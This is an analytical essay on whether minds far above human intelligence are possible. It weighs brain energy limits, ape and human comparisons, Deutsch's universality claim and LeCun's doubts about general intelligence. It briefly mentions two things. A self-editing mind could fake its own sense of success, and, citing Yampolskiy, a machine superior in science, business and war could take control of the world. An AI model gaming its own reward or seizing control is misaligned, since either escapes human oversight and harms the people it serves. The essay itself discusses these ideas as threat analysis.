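If 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it only about 20 times faster than one. Extra processors may be more useful for considering more possibilities at once than for reaching one conclusion sooner. But even a small gain in speed adds up, since a mind that thinks 10 per cent faster than its rivals does over a month of extra thinking every year.

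A digital mind's ability to edit itself may matter more. Sotala reports that one standard planning problem became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware made it about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 times faster. Few problems improve that much, but the example shows how much better algorithms can achieve on the same hardware. A digital mind could make thousands of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them all and keep the best. A mind that edits its own motives could also harm itself, for example by making itself feel that it had succeeded when it had not.

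Copying machine minds changes their number as well as their quality. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that even if people could afford only a few digital minds at first, the number could soon grow exponentially until something else limited it (quoted in *Digital Minds*). Companies already train a language model once and run many copies of it. Passing a single skill from one network to another is harder than copying a whole mind, because separately trained networks store knowledge differently.

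### The physical minimum for computing

None of these advantages would amount to much if computers needed impossible amounts of energy to match a brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts therefore has enough power for 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, erasures a second. Estimates of its activity range from perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second, where an event is one signal arriving at a synapse. The brain thus uses enough energy on each event to erase between 700,000 and 70 million bits.

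A synaptic event does more than erase one bit, so the brain may not be that wasteful. The event weights an incoming signal, which is roughly like multiplying two numbers. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, puts the physical minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than 16 erasures. On that basis, the brain would still use about 40,000 to 4 million times the minimum.

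Cannell argues that the brain is nevertheless close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. A bit with only the minimum energy flips at random about half the time, so he allows up to about 50 times that energy for reliability. He treats every nanometre of wire as a separate device that spends energy on each bit passing through it, which means the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Synapses work with continuous quantities, and he calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

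He also defends the brain's slowness. A brain that ran a million times faster would need about 10 million watts, and a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvins without active cooling. He argues that, for a fixed supply of energy, a huge memory that works slowly is better than a small one that works fast.

Critics disputed the physics behind Cannell's limit on wiring. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. The energy that makes a bit reliable can also be recovered in principle. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which lose this energy, and that nobody yet knows whether machines that recover it would be practical. His limit is therefore an engineering problem that inventors may overcome, rather than a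 law of nature.

Other objections apply to conventional wires too. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result of a contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical criticism of his essay. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, argued that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at almost the same time, so the wire does not pass a bit along from one nanometre to the next. In a worked example, an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (0.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's minimum of about 10 femtojoules. The organiser, who had given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it, though he still thought that many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

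Physicists differ on how efficient the brain is likely to be. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert thought the brain's high energy use made it reasonable to presume that evolution had strongly favoured efficiency. He also said that physicists in his field regard computers designed to avoid erasing bits as a non-starter, which supports Cannell's decision to set them aside.

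Even if Cannell is right, his limit concerns thinking per watt, and a machine can use more watts. A computer that needed 1,000 times the brain's power to match one person would draw 20 kilowatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 3 dollars an hour, less than most employers in rich countries must pay a worker. Brains could not use that much power, because the body had to find the food to supply it. Cannell's argument bears more on how quickly machines could improve than on whether they could surpass people.

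### Why evolution need not have found the best design

Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, according to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, quoted in Scientific American. This is some evidence for the common assumption that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have nearly perfected brains, since a solution that separate lineages arrive at may be hard to improve on. But all these animals' brains are built from neurons, so the similarity shows at most that these are good circuits for neurons.

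When someone proposes an improvement to humans, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why we have not already evolved it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge, and think it has three kinds of good answer.

- Conditions may have changed. A brain that burned more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but it might be a bargain for someone with a full refrigerator.
- Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what people value. Someone who gives up having children to work on mathematics has failed by evolution's standard, whatever she proves.
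- Some designs may be out of reach. Evolution can only proceed through small genetic changes, each of which has to survive, and it never had access to steel or silicon.

Brain size illustrates the first answer. Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, so size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ability. If larger brains do cause some of that advantage, the need for more food and the danger of difficult births may have kept brains from evolving to be even larger. Their challenge also counts against careless optimism, because if we can't explain why evolution hasn't already made an improvement, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

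The physicist Stephen Hsu used genetics to argue that human intelligence could rise much further even without new materials. Thousands of gene variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and nobody has inherited all the favourable ones. Suppose there are 10,000 with equal effects, and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. The average person then has 5,000 favourable variants, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 / 50 = 100 standard deviations above the average. Nobody has come close to this, since only about one person in a billion is even six standard deviations above average.

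Unlike the work on wiring, Hsu's argument gives a reason to think that evolution has not yet found the best combination even of the genes people already have. Animal breeding gives the argument some support. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders more than quadrupled the weight of eight-week-old meat chickens, taking them far beyond the original range of weights. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, and variants that raise intelligence might also do harm when combined in large numbers.

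The calculation also assumes that effects that add up among ordinary people would keep adding up far beyond the human range. Ten variants that each thicken axons slightly might each help a little, but a thousand might leave no room for anything else. If Hofman and Cochrane and colleagues are even roughly right, the gains would level off long before 100 standard deviations. An IQ score that high would mean little anyway, because IQ measures a person's rank among other people and there would be nobody to compare them with.

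## The comparison with apes, mice and insects

The best-known argument for claim 2, that intelligence far above the human level is possible, compares people with other animals. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, yet only people have walked on the Moon. If a small difference between brains made such a large difference in power, another small difference might produce minds that surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees.

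1. Fairly small changes to the brain separated humans from other apes.
2. Those changes made humans enormously more powerful.
3. Further changes of about the same size are possible, in brains or in machines.
4. Such changes would again increase power by about as much.

Step 4 extends the argument from the gap below us to the gap above us, and facts about animals alone can't establish it. A small change can bring a large gain without further changes bringing more, as when filing a key slightly makes it open a lock. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defended something like step 4 by arguing that nobody knows of a reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. Limits specific to neurons might be such a reason, but only for brains.

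### How small was the step from ape to human?

Step 1 looks right if the number of neurons is a fair way to compare brains.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | How many times more a human has |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | About 1 million | 86,000 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 2.6 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 0.3 |

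The ape and human figures are estimates from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the true human number could be between 61 and 99 billion. Even with that uncertainty, a human has only two to four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, while a chimpanzee has about 400 times as many as a mouse. The ratio of human to chimpanzee brain volume is similar. Chimpanzee brains occupy about 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, and the average human braincase holds about 1,350, according to *Messing with the mind*. The human volume is triple that of our ancestors 3 million years ago.

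Apart from its size, the human brain seems to be an ordinary primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that its mass, its volumes of grey and white matter and the share of its neurons found in the cortex are all as expected for a primate with that many neurons. The genetic changes behind the extra neurons may also have been small. In laboratory-grown brain tissue, one stage in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasts about 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 hours in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, by prolonging growth before birth, may help explain why human brains are so large.

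But elephants show that the total number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 per cent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That leaves fewer than 6 billion in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human.

Yudkowsky thinks that brain size explains little of the difference between apes and people, and that how the brain processes information explains most of it. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if quadrupling an early ancestor's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have taken much less time. If he is right, the table makes step 1 look stronger than it is, because counting brain cells leaves out millions of years of improvement in how they are connected.

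### Yudkowsky's redrawn scale

*My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the low end of a long line of intelligence, with the last two almost touching. People usually picture a much shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky puts the two men close together because their brains have the same design, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. On this scale, a machine that improved steadily from mouse level through chimpanzee level would then pass from the dullest human to the brightest almost at once.

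The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, since he reserved the right-hand end for minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He also admitted that he had encountered such minds only in science fiction, and that treating fiction as evidence is a fallacy. The empty space beyond Einstein therefore illustrates the idea that minds could be far more intelligent than his, but it is not evidence for that idea.

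The positions of the four points are also open to question. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. If shared brain parts set the positions, a mouse would be at almost the same point as Einstein, so a list of these parts cannot show how far apart the points should be.

A numerical measure doesn't solve the problem. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is normal for its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Nobody has shown which calculation is appropriate. The quotient is also unreliable.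 *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that it fails to explain how capuchin monkeys and gorillas compare in ability.

Human brains also vary more than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Three studies described in *The uniqueness of the human brain* counted neurons in the cortex, and in each the highest count was at least double the lowest. Some of that spread may come from counting errors. If most of it is real, two people's cortical neuron counts can differ by a factor not far below the threefold difference in total neurons between chimpanzees and humans.

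### How wide is the human range?

If the human range were as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it, machines should have crossed it quickly in the skills they have mastered. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at how long this took in board games. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* covers checkers and chess, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) covers Go.

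| Game | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | A program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952 | Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994 | About 40 years |
| Chess | Programs played at a rating of about 1300 | Programs reached about 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Go | Programs could beat human beginners before 1987 | AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017 | Over 30 years |

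The chess ratings show how far apart people can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should expect to score this fraction of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A beginner rated 800 is 2,000 points below a champion rated 2,800, so the beginner should score about one point in 100,000 games between them. Outside games, AI Impacts cites a 1957 survey of laboratories, which found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, although all of them were able enough to have the job.

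These crossing times are evidence against a very narrow human range, but they don't measure the range of intelligence. A champion differs from a beginner mainly in years of practice, and AI Impacts allows that general intelligence may behave differently because training affects it less. Chess is also far from anything brains evolved to do. The Slate Star Codex post compares a person playing chess to a girl whose powerful computer can run only the building game Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be absurdly slow. The worst human players may be about as bad as possible, in which case the human range in chess is wide because it covers nearly the whole scale below the champion.

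Progress through the range of human ability was also uneven. Go programs improved gradually for decades, then went from amateur strength to beating one of the world's best players within a few years. Yudkowsky has since conceded that the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is "a little broader" than he used to think, because even AlphaGo took a couple of years to get from professional level to the top. He added that programs seem to be getting through the human range faster, as Go took less time than chess.

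Yudkowsky made a larger concession, perhaps without intending to, in a late 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then sceptical of several of his arguments. Yudkowsky said that if only the least intelligent tenth of humanity had existed, it might have taken a very long time to invent science, or never have done so. People whose brains have the same design can therefore differ in whether they could invent science. This is compatible with his scale if distance on it means difference in design, but the scale is then a poor guide to what the minds on it can achieve.

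### Why the human range says little about improvement

Grace thinks a wide range of human intelligence would do little to support the animal analogy, though it might seem to show that slight differences between brains have large effects. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow cars may only have broken fuel tanks, which take an afternoon to mend, whereas getting from the first cars to a rocket car took two centuries of engineering. Someone building a car from scratch could therefore match the slowest car in the yard and still be far from matching the fastest. Similarly, the cleverest people may have better-built brains of the same design as everyone else's.

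Harmful mutations could produce such differences. Suppose, for illustration, that a mutation arises in one birth in 100,000 and its carriers have 1 per cent fewer children. The mutation becomes more common until selection removes it as fast as it arises, which happens when about one person in 1,000 has it (0.00001 / 0.01). If 5,000 such mutations affect the brain, the average person has five, but a few people have none and others have ten or more. Intelligence would then vary a good deal, however hard it is to design a better brain.

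Grace's point counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that machines will pass through the human range in a moment. It also counts against treating Einstein as a sign that minds far beyond his would be easy to make, because he may simply have had less wrong with him. The Slate Star Codex post accepts that mutations may explain the variation in human intelligence, but calls it strange that this variation is so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person. One explanation it suggests is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a badly damaged human mind outperforms a chimpanzee's. That would strengthen step 2 of the analogy further, provided the human advantage belongs to individual minds.

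### Apes and young children on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested what individual minds can do before culture has had much time to shape them. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, none of whom had seen the tasks before. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. Testing took each participant three to five hours over several days.

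The children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans are mainly specialised for learning from one another.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
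| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing out a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Understanding what someone meant to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The overall result supports the second prediction. But the children's social lead depends heavily on one task, copying a demonstration, which had only three trials and counted for a third of the social score. Without it, children average about 69 per cent and chimpanzees about 49 per cent, so the children's score falls from about twice the chimpanzees' to about 1.4 times.

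The children also did better on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might therefore be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to general intelligence than to a social gift. The researchers had less reason to worry that the apes were uneasy with human experimenters, because the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects.

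A tie between toddlers and chimpanzees with an average age of ten doesn't show that adults of the two species would tie. Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that children already led apes in social skills at age two and that the lead had grown by four. The physical tasks may also be a poor measure of intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the tests as apes, although monkeys' brains are much smaller. In a more recent study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens also performed similarly to great apes. Tests that barely separate ravens from chimpanzees might also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

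### Culture as a one-time jump

The experiment's strongest result, that children copy and apes mostly don't, fits an explanation of human power based on cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2007), one of Herrmann's co-authors, wrote that human thinking is distinctive because people learn through others and work together, not because each has more brainpower. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success*, partly with evidence from European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals, but they had not inherited the locals' techniques for finding and preparing food.

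On this explanation, step 2 of the analogy attributes to individual brains power that comes from groups. Suppose that a species' power is its members' average ability multiplied by their number and by the knowledge each inherits. If humans were 1.5 times as able as chimpanzees, 20,000 times as numerous, and inherited 1,000 times as much knowledge, they would be 30 million times as powerful. But minds 1.5 times as able as humans, with the same numbers and inherited knowledge, would be only 1.5 times as powerful as humans.

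The figure of 1.5 comes from *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay labelled as speculation. It proposes that humans have language and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates. If so, machines might become geniuses but nothing incomparably greater, since a species can acquire language only once. The essay cites children who grew up among animals as evidence that people without language are not obviously cleverer than animals. This evidence is weak because the few well-documented cases of children deprived of language also involved severe neglect, which could have harmed their development in other ways.

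Ngo applied the cultural explanation to machines. He told Yudkowsky that he had once found the rapid rise of humans a fairly convincing reason to expect a rapid rise of AI, but changed his mind after studying how it happened. He argued that humans rose quickly partly because of a sharp shift to culture, and that nothing similar will happen when companies train AI systems. A language model learns from human writing from the start, so it already has the culture that set humans apart from apes. Ngo also said the shift was so sharp because humans had no other species to learn culture from, whereas people will be there to do what machines can't yet do, which should make the effects of AI more gradual.

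This objection does not refute claim 2. Minds far above ours might still be possible, but the gap between apes and humans would no longer be evidence for them.

### How well does Yudkowsky answer the objection?

Yudkowsky had considered this objection eight years earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly by looking at brain size. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour using less energy on the brain, and the brain would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew even as they became more efficient. He inferred that better thinking must have kept improving survival and reproduction, and that larger brains must have kept producing better thinking. The same history also refutes the idea that each step up in intelligence needs a vast increase in hardware,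 since he estimated that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The inference is sound but limited, because a growing brain also fits the cultural explanation. The more there is to learn from other people, the more useful it is to have a brain that learns and remembers well, so culture could have sustained the returns on larger brains. Individual ability and social learning may well have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo orangutans of the more sociable Sumatran species solved problems better than those of the more solitary Bornean species. Human brains have also stopped growing, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the returns may have levelled off recently and that we can infer almost nothing from the evidence about the returns on a still bigger brain.

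He accepted that culture, the ability to pass on knowledge, might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, but doubted that humans are far past it. Machines that copied whole minds and shared their thoughts would pass on knowledge far better than people do, so humans might be only 1 per cent of the way beyond the threshold. In the debate with Ngo he added that brains cannot be joined together or enlarged at will, while machines probably can. Ngo answered that it was hard to make a trained network better by giving it more computing power when it runs. That objection is weaker now, since developers have released models that do better when they compute for longer before answering.

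Yudkowsky recognised that his case would not be proved even if humans were only 1 per cent past the threshold, because moving from no sharing of knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit. He cited the printing press as evidence against this objection. It only improved on writing, yet he suggested that it enabled larger gains than writing or speech had. This is his best evidence, because the press came after humans had crossed the threshold. But about 300 years separate the press from the Industrial Revolution, and coal, trade and a growing population also contributed to the gains.

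The reply succeeds against anyone who claims that inherited knowledge was the last great advantage a mind could gain. Even *How Smart Are Humans?* grants that machines could gain most of the power on Earth through speed and copying. But the reply doesn't support the animal analogy, because it replaces step 4 with a separate argument about what machines can do that brains cannot, and that argument doesn't depend on comparing humans with other animals. Yudkowsky's more general remark, that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every important threshold, is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the next one would matter.

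## Could human intelligence already be near a ceiling?

Some writers give reasons to doubt claim 2 itself, not just the comparison with apes. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the study of quantum computation, holds that people can already understand anything any mind could. Other critics think that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning, or that the world itself limits what intelligence can achieve.

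### Universality

Universality is the claim that no kind of mind is higher than one that can follow any computation or understand any explanation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) used this claim to argue against the fear that people will one day be to machines as insects are to people. He argued that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other. A human brain can therefore think whatever a machine can, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can add more of both.

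The argument relies on a result that Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed list of rules. Turing proved that one such machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. Any laptop could do the same if it had unlimited memory. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper could too, because each step only requires reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing a symbol and moving along.

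Turing's proof is about what a machine can compute eventually, regardless of how long it takes. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would complete a century of thought in about 53 minutes. It would have the same range as ours in Turing's sense, but against a human opponent it could put a lifetime of planning into its next move in under an hour. Similarly, if a program performs a trillion steps of arithmetic to produce one word, a person doing one step a second would need about 32,000 years to produce the same word.

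The proof also assumes unlimited memory. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that no real computer has infinite memory or time, so machines made of different materials are not equivalent in practice. Kelly is arguing against the hope of building humanlike minds in silicon, but his point counts equally against Deutsch.

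Turing's proof also does not cover learning, because it assumes that someone has already written the program. Two universal machines could differ enormously in how many examples they need to learn to speak a language or predict an eclipse. Supporters of universality often accept this. They say that an ant's nervous system might also be a universal computer if it had extra memory, but that nobody can teach an ant arithmetic, whereas people can learn anything. Their claim is therefore about the brain's software, and the proof does not support it.

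In a separate argument about software, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper and argues that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that every thinker, human or machine, must do so in fundamentally the same way. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he adds that if other minds could understand things forever closed to us, the world would not be explicable. He regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural.

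Neither point rules out a much better thinker. Of two minds that both work by guessing and criticising, one may need ten guesses where the other needs ten million. Some minds may also be unable to understand explanations that others can. A commenter on the same LessWrong post observed that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so carry out any computation, with no idea what the steps were for. Someone who worked through a machine's program by hand for 32,000 years might likewise reach the right answer without understanding it.

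Deutsch believes that our ancestors could create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago but discovered almost nothing because their cultures punished new ideas. If he is right, even minds with unlimited range can make almost no progress for a very long time, so two minds with the same range could achieve vastly different amounts.

Differences among people are a further difficulty. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of Americans were in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether such people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they wanted to enough. Except in people with brain defects, he attributed the low scores to software, meaning what people have learned and what they care about. He compared low scorers to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin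 but will never put in the work.

Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adults might unconsciously respond to some shared trait, perhaps in the twins' appearance, and treat them alike. That is possible, but adults in different homes would have to react the same way to a trait no researcher has identified. Inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation. If Deutsch accepted that explanation, he could still call these differences of speed and memory. But he would then have to admit that differences in speed and memory can decide whether a person ever masters quantum computing, and a machine could have far more of both.

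His remaining defence is that people can add the same hardware to themselves. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, argued that if an enhanced brain became enormously more intelligent, the growth would be in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. The combined mind would then be universal, but the human contribution to it would be hard to find.

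### Intelligence as many abilities

Kelly argues that intelligence can't be ranked on a single ladder, with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, he says, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He expects machines to think in many new ways without being "above" us.

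In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, any overall score depends on how much weight each one gets, and they see no correct set of weights.

| Mind | Designing experiments | Negotiating | Average with equal weights | Average if experiments count three times as much |
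|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 77.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 90 | 92.5 |

Whether one mind is more intelligent than another depends on how much weight we give each ability. This is also a problem for predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially, because a growth curve plots a single quantity.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence makes some comparisons between minds arbitrary, but a mind that beats another at every task is smarter however the tasks are weighted. Superintelligence is defined in much the same way, as outperforming humans at practically every intellectual activity, so Kelly is wrong to call "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

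Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that machines may become extremely capable, but doubt that they will surpass people at virtually everything. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but can also mislabel a picture because of changes too slight for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They therefore reject critics' claim that such errors prove the programs understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

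Strange intelligence may be enough for succession. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that a machine need only be superior in a few strategic domains to be dangerous. A machine that excelled at science, business and war could take control of the world even if it could not do ordinary tasks such as folding laundry. Kelly's trade-offs may not prevent succession either, because a large computer can store many specialised programs and choose among them. Kelly remarks that no single industrial machine outperforms an average person at every physical task, but machines as a class do, and together they replaced most manual labour.

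Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer the objection in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They name the computer scientist Ernest Davis's paper *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* as an example of the objection. They agree that intelligence is not one quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, yet humans still far surpass chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open between machines and people.

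This reply answers anyone who thinks that one mind can't greatly outmatch another because there are many kinds of ability. But it gives no independent reason to expect such a gap between machines and humans, since much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from culture.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, also denies that humans have general intelligence, but his reason suggests there is more room for intelligence above the human level. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept was "complete BS" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain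 incorrect", citing the invention of chess, science and modern engineering by a species that evolved to hunt and gather. According to a summary carried by the trading platform Webull, LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about words. He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, or able to run any program given unlimited resources, but said it is very inefficient at most problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

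A rule that answers yes or no to every pattern of n on-off switches must cover 2ⁿ patterns, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Ten switches have 1,024 patterns, which allow about 10³⁰⁸ rules. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses can hold 10¹⁵ bits. With 50 switches, there are more rules than a memory of that size has possible states, so a brain with that capacity could not store a different description for each rule.

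No machine of realistic size could either, and nearly all these rules are useless because they assign answers with no pattern. Chollet, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, makes a related point about the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the laws of physics make some kinds of problem far more common than others, and a mind only needs to handle those. Counting the possible rules therefore shows that no mind can be perfectly general, but not that there is any useful ability humans lack.

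LeCun's better evidence comes from particular tasks. He imagines cutting the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but even someone whose nerve was rewired in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A computer program that made no assumption about the order of the fibres would lose nothing. Chollet's example is planning a route through a set of cities. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city.

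In February 2026 LeCun told a summit in India that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine problems beyond their understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. If he is right, Hassabis's examples are weaker than they look, because people would notice the sciences they had invented and not those they had missed. A later paper that LeCun co-wrote proposes replacing the usual goal of general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. LeCun thinks a great deal is beyond human understanding and Deutsch thinks nothing is, so they cannot both be used to defend a ceiling at the human level.

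### Problems that more intelligence cannot solve

Some problems have a best answer, which no greater intelligence can improve on. Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and so would two superintelligences. Programmers have solved checkers, so no future player can do better than their program's perfect play. Chess has a best strategy too, but Hutter notes that no practical computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end. Extra intelligence doesn't help at noughts and crosses, but it could remain useful in chess almost indefinitely.

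Other problems can't be solved by any general method. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that faster computers can't change this.

Many solvable problems also become harder much faster than computers improve. To find the shortest round trip through n cities by checking every route, a computer has to compare (n − 1)!/2 routes, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. For 20 cities this is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which would take nearly two years at a billion routes a second. A computer a million times faster could manage only 24 cities in the same time.

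The difficulty in that example limits a mind that is only fast more than one that can find better methods. Mathematicians have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points by ruling out vast numbers of routes without checking each one. Walsh acknowledges that such shortcuts often work, and that the theory of hard problems mostly concerns the worst cases. He adds that for some problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to find.

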